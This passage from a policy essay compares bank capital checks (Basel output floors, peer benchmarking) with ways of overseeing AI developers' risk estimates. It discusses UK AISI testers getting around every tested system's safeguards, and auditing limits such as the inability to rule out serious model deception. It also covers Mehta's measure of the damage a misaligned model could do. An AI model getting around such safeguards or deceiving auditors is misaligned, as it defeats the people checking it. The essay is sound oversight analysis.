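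Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may meet the old description but do not meet the new one. It says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, and does not cite rivals as a reason. A developer can therefore relax a rule without invoking a competitor clause, and a search for uses of these clauses would miss the change.

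## What other checks can show about a shared error

Supervisors can keep comparing firms to find individual errors, and use an outside reference point to check whether the firms' estimates as a group are too high or too low. Default records take years to build up, and there is no record of catastrophic AI harm, so regulators and researchers have turned to checks that can be used sooner. These include fixed formulas, written criteria, attacks by outside testers and forecasts from people with no stake in the answer. Each of these checks can also be wrong, in different ways.

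### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee set an output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's RWA. The bank calculates its total RWA once with its models and once with the regulators' standard methods, and has to use at least 72.5% of the second figure. If every bank halved its PDs, the peer median would halve too, but the floor would not change.

The German loans show how much of a shared error a floor can offset. If the standard weight for a company without a credit rating is 100%, the floor is €5.8 of capital per €100 lent. For the approved loans that looked safest, the banks' PDs implied €1.9 and the actual default rate implied €6.1. The floor would have raised the capital of a bank that held only such loans to €5.8, nearly the right amount.

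But the floor applies to a bank's total, so cautious figures for some loans can offset optimistic ones for others. A bank with equal amounts in all four groups of German loans would have reported an average of €6.5 per €100, when it needed €9.4 based on actual default rates. Because €6.5 is above the floor, the floor would have changed nothing. It would not have affected the five banks in the earlier example either. Under the Basel formula, the capital for their loan drops below €5.8 million only when the PD falls to about 0.55%, and the lowest PD any of them reported was 0.6%.

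The floor therefore limits shared optimism without measuring it. A bank below the floor may have very safe customers, and one above it may have badly wrong risk estimates. The EU's floor began at 50% in 2025 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. According to the European Banking Authority's *The European banking sector enters period of geopolitical uncertainty* (2026), the floor determined the requirements of two banks in December 2025, and at full strength would determine those of 33 and raise minimum Tier 1 capital by an average of 4.7%. These figures leave out some temporary reliefs, whose expiry will probably raise the total. A supervisor can use the figures to see how far banks' model results fall below those from a fixed table, but not which results are right.

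The floor gives banks less incentive to shade their estimates, because a bank whose requirement comes from the table saves nothing by reporting a lower PD. It also gives them less reason to maintain good models. *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, a Risk.net article on the new trading rules, explains that a bank's credit models can use up the whole permitted saving, which removes the commercial case for modelling its other risks. If banks give up their models, supervisors will have fewer independent estimates to compare.

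### Arguments for loosening the floor

French supervisors want to change the output floor. Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reports that a deputy at the ACPR, France's banking supervisor, thinks the European Central Bank's review of models and other repairs have already tackled the variability of risk-weighted assets (RWA). The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gave unexplained differences between banks as one reason for the reforms and banks' incentive to minimise their risk weights as another. Narrower dispersion would address the first reason but not the second.

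The French official may still be right that the floor is too high, since recent European PDs have been above recorded default rates, but the agreement between banks is not evidence for this.

Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, reports that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted the push for capital relief. The Commission plans to propose banking legislation in the first quarter of 2027, and PwC Legal's *The European Commission’s Report on Banking Competitiveness* (2026) lists the output floor among the topics under discussion.

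Under one of the rules up for review, an outside anchor can depend on the firms it is supposed to check. Until 2032, EU banks calculating the floor may use a weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if their own PD for it is no higher than 0.5%. A bank that lowers its estimate from 0.6% to 0.5% therefore also lowers the floor, from €5.8 to about €3.8 per €100. Shared optimism about such companies would lower both the estimates and the floor.

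The rules the United States proposed in March 2026 leave a similar gap. According to the law firm Debevoise (2026), the largest banks would no longer use their own models to set capital for credit risk. A bank's internal rating would still determine whether a company counts as investment grade and gets the 65% risk weight, so every bank would gain from a generous rating at that one boundary. The proposal would require a yearly independent validation of the rating system, including a check against external information. For trading, where some internal models would remain, Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the American rules would not apply the 72.5% floor.

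Britain plans to apply the Basel package from January 2027 and the full floor by 2030, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). If all these plans go ahead, economists can then check whether banks' estimates drift differently under a floor, a fixed table and a mixture of the two.

### Scoring AI developers against fixed criteria

AI regulators have no table of risk weights, but they can judge safety frameworks against a standard that does not come from the developers. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve developers from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

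Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Anthropic would look exemplary in a ranking, with nearly twice the median score, but on the fixed scale its framework has about a third of what the researchers think a framework should contain.

The researchers also calculated that an imaginary company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Peer comparison could reveal the gap between the typical framework's score and 54%, because some competitor already does what is missing, but not the gap between 54% and 100%, which consists of practices no competitor has fully adopted.

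| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice | Missing from the median but found at a peer | Missing everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points | 61 points |
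| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 points | 46 points |

If a regulator told every developer to match its best peer, governance would improve most, because most of the pieces are already in place at one company or another. Analysis and evaluation, the area closest to risk judgment, would improve least. No developer states the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None gives more than the barest mention of a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks that may succeed.

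The most worrying shared gap is in the search for unknown risks. All twelve developers scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding kinds of danger not already on their lists. A developer that never looks for a danger in effect puts its probability at zero, and if no developer looks, their estimates for it will match. The 2026 incidents were partly of this kind, since neither Anthropic nor AISI had tested for the behaviour that caused them.

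The criteria have weaknesses of their own. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company can do well by promising things it doesn't do. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had led readers to expect. A company can also do well by setting a danger threshold that no model will reach until it is too late, and a careful company that writes little down will score too low. The scores depend heavily on which criteria are chosen and how they are weighted. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, while another ranking, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

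A low score therefore shows that outsiders have little with which to check a developer's risk judgments, not that those judgments are too optimistic. The scale's best feature is that the researchers keep it fixed, so they can score later versions of each framework the same way. They have already found companies weakening a commitment without a clear explanation. They assessed Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite, so the next round will be a good test of the method.

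### Attacks by outside testers

A tester who tries to break a safeguard doesn't need to know how well other companies' safeguards work, because the attack either succeeds or fails. Gray Swan's cheating tests have the same kind of fixed reference point.

The UK AI Security Institute has attacked the safeguards of several leading developers' systems, and it mostly publishes the results in general terms, without naming the companies. Its testers have reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. This took minutes for some systems and hours of expert work for others, and the effort required has risen for the best-protected ones. A peer comparison would detect that difference and rank the hardest system to break first. But if several developers had each concluded that a skilled attacker could not get through, they would all have been wrong in the same direction, and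 the comparison would not have shown it.

These results can mislead in either direction. A safeguard may survive only because the testers had too little time or skill. One that they break may still stop nearly everyone who would misuse the model, because few criminals have the institute's expertise. Even if testers break every safeguard, that is therefore weak evidence of how much harm will follow. Testers also share methods, and a weakness that none of them knows how to exploit will stay hidden at every company.

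Testers' access makes a large difference too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes weighting testers' hours by level of access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, an hour with permission to retrain the model as 0.7, and an hour with only the public interface as 0.2. On this scale, a developer that advertises 1,000 hours of outside testing through the public interface has had the equivalent of 200 hours with full access. The weights are placeholders, but the principle is sound, and a supervisor who applied it would not treat two companies' test results as comparable when one gave its testers far less access.

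Developers also control much of what the public learns. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work by outsiders who get confidential access. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored commits the company to letting outside testers report findings without interference. If companies block or soften bad results, the published results will look reassuring across the industry.

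Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its own method will approve a bad method that the whole industry uses. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, as issuers of mortgage securities may have done with rating agencies. They describe four levels of assurance. Current practice at its best reaches the first, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. The top two are not yet feasible, including the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception.

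### Forecasts from people with no stake

Since developers publish almost no probabilities, nobody can directly measure how far their estimates differ from those of disinterested forecasters. The nearest comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together specialists on catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting ordinary political and economic questions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI specialists' median was 3%, about eight times as high.

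Outside forecasts may not expose an optimistic industry. The superforecasters had the least at stake, and they were the least worried. The AI specialists are only a rough stand-in for the companies, since many worked elsewhere and some people choose to study AI risk because it already worries them. But a supervisor who had used the superforecasters as an anchor would have concluded that the specialists were too pessimistic.

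The superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason for doubt. Their median forecast for an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who expect slow progress will tend to give low estimates of the harm that progress might do. Both groups' forecasts were too late, and comparing them with each other would have shown only that the superforecasters' was later.

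Outside forecasts are more useful when they are conditional on a stated event. In a 2025 study by the same institute, the median expert estimate for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the study reported that a model had probably already done so.

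A supervisor could present such a forecast to every developer whose model passes the test. A company that judged the added risk to be small would have to explain why it disagrees with the predicted fivefold increase. The forecast may be wrong, because it has not been tested against outcomes and the experts may rely on the same few studies as the developers, but the experts gain nothing from a low figure.

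### Watching the whole sector

All the checks so far examine one firm or one model at a time, even when someone repeats them across an industry. After 2008, bank regulators added macroprudential supervision, which looks for risks that build up across many banks at once. Mehta thinks AI governance has little supervision of this kind. For example, a way of tricking one company's model may also work on other companies' similar models before any single company has finished its review.

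Under the proposal, developers and outside testers would send standard reports to a government coordinator, which would check whether the companies share base models, training data, cloud providers, test suites or software tools, and whether staff move between them. The coordinator would raise an alarm if the same type of attack worked at two or more companies within a set period, or if several companies crossed a danger threshold at about the same time.

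Knowing which tests developers use would help a coordinator judge how correlated their errors are, which their risk estimates alone can't reveal. If nine developers use the same biology test, their nine reassuring results are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones. A coordinator that knows this can commission a different test instead of asking for a tenth result from the old one.

Mehta also proposes a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do, which multiplies three things:

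training compute × autonomy × reach

Companies would publish their own figure beside one calculated from a standard table, as banks calculate risk-weighted assets in two ways. The supervisor could then ask about any gap between the two, even if all the companies had made their own figures too optimistic by the same amount.

But Mehta's formula scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry, so the scale moves with the frontier. Suppose one model scores 1.0 for autonomy and another 0.5. If both can do twice as much without supervision a year later, their scores will be the same as before. A rise common to the whole industry cancels out, just as a shared bias cancels out between banks. Compute is measured on an absolute scale and would pick up some of the change. Mehta also wants a separate index of how fast the industry's capabilities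 are growing, based partly on fixed danger thresholds and standard tests. That would catch more of the change, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be simpler.

Nobody has tried the system, and the two American agencies that Mehta suggests as hosts have no mandate to demand such reports. Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with Basel doesn't hold in every respect. An auditor can't check an AI company's "capital" against its accounts, and no central bank can step in if the safeguards fail. Mehta also concedes that precise-looking ratios could falsely reassure people, and plans to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

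### Changing the comparison itself

Supervisors could also make peer benchmarking less likely to pull firms' estimates together. The simplest change is to collect estimates before firms see one another's. EU banks already report by a common date, so no bank sees the others' figures for that year before submitting its own. But they have seen the previous year's results, and their lending doesn't change much in twelve months. AI developers publish one after another, so each can read its rivals' reports before writing its own. A regulator could give all the developers the same scenarios and ask for sealed answers. No regulator appears to have done this.

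Many particle physics experiments now use a stricter version called blind analysis. The physicists hide the final result from themselves, often by adding an unknown number to it, until they have settled their method and finished looking for mistakes. A bank can't easily hide a PD from its own staff, but a supervisor can keep each bank's first answer and ask for the evidence behind every later revision towards the median.

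A second change would be for supervisors to stop giving firms a median to aim at. The EBA could show a bank the default rate for similar borrowers, or tell it only that an estimate needs explaining. The EBA has not tried this, and it would slow the correction of individual errors, because the comparison it now sends helps banks notice careless ones.

LIBOR is a partial precedent. From 2013 the organisers waited three months before publishing each bank's individual reports, so that a high figure would no longer alarm traders the same morning. The reforms also brought LIBOR under formal regulation, so nobody can say how much the delay achieved on its own.

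Supervisors could also question high outliers as seriously as low ones. At present they mostly ask whether a bank can justify a flagged estimate, but it would be more useful to ask what the bank knows. Suppose Bank 5, which reported a PD of 1.9%, shows that 40 of its 2,000 similar borrowers defaulted in an ordinary year. The median PD of 1.2% implies 24 defaults. The supervisor can then ask the other four banks for their counts, and may find that the median is too low. If Bank 5 turns out to be needlessly cautious, the supervisor has only had to send a few letters. No supervisor appears to use high outliers systematically in this way, although Article 78 doesn't prevent it.

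The last change is to track the level of the estimates over time as well as their spread. The EBA does some of this when it compares average PDs with ten years of defaults. It could also track the average PD for its list of common counterparties. If banks' average PD for the same thousand companies fell from 1.2% to 1.0% while defaults and bond prices stayed the same, a change of customers could not explain the fall, and every bank would need to explain it to the supervisor.

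For AI, a regulator could keep an old model and a fixed set of scenarios, and ask developers to judge both again each year. If they rated the same model as less dangerous, they would have to point to new evidence or admit to a lower standard. SaferAI's fixed scoring method comes closest to this, but it tracks what companies promise, not how they judge risk.

Supervisors could also copy the chemists' use of samples of known content. A bank supervisor could add anonymised files of past borrowers to a benchmarking exercise and compare the banks' PDs with how many of those borrowers defaulted. AI developers could similarly predict the result of an outside test before it takes place. A prediction of how long a safeguard will hold against AISI's testers can be proved wrong within weeks, and if every company's prediction is too high, the results will reveal the shared error.
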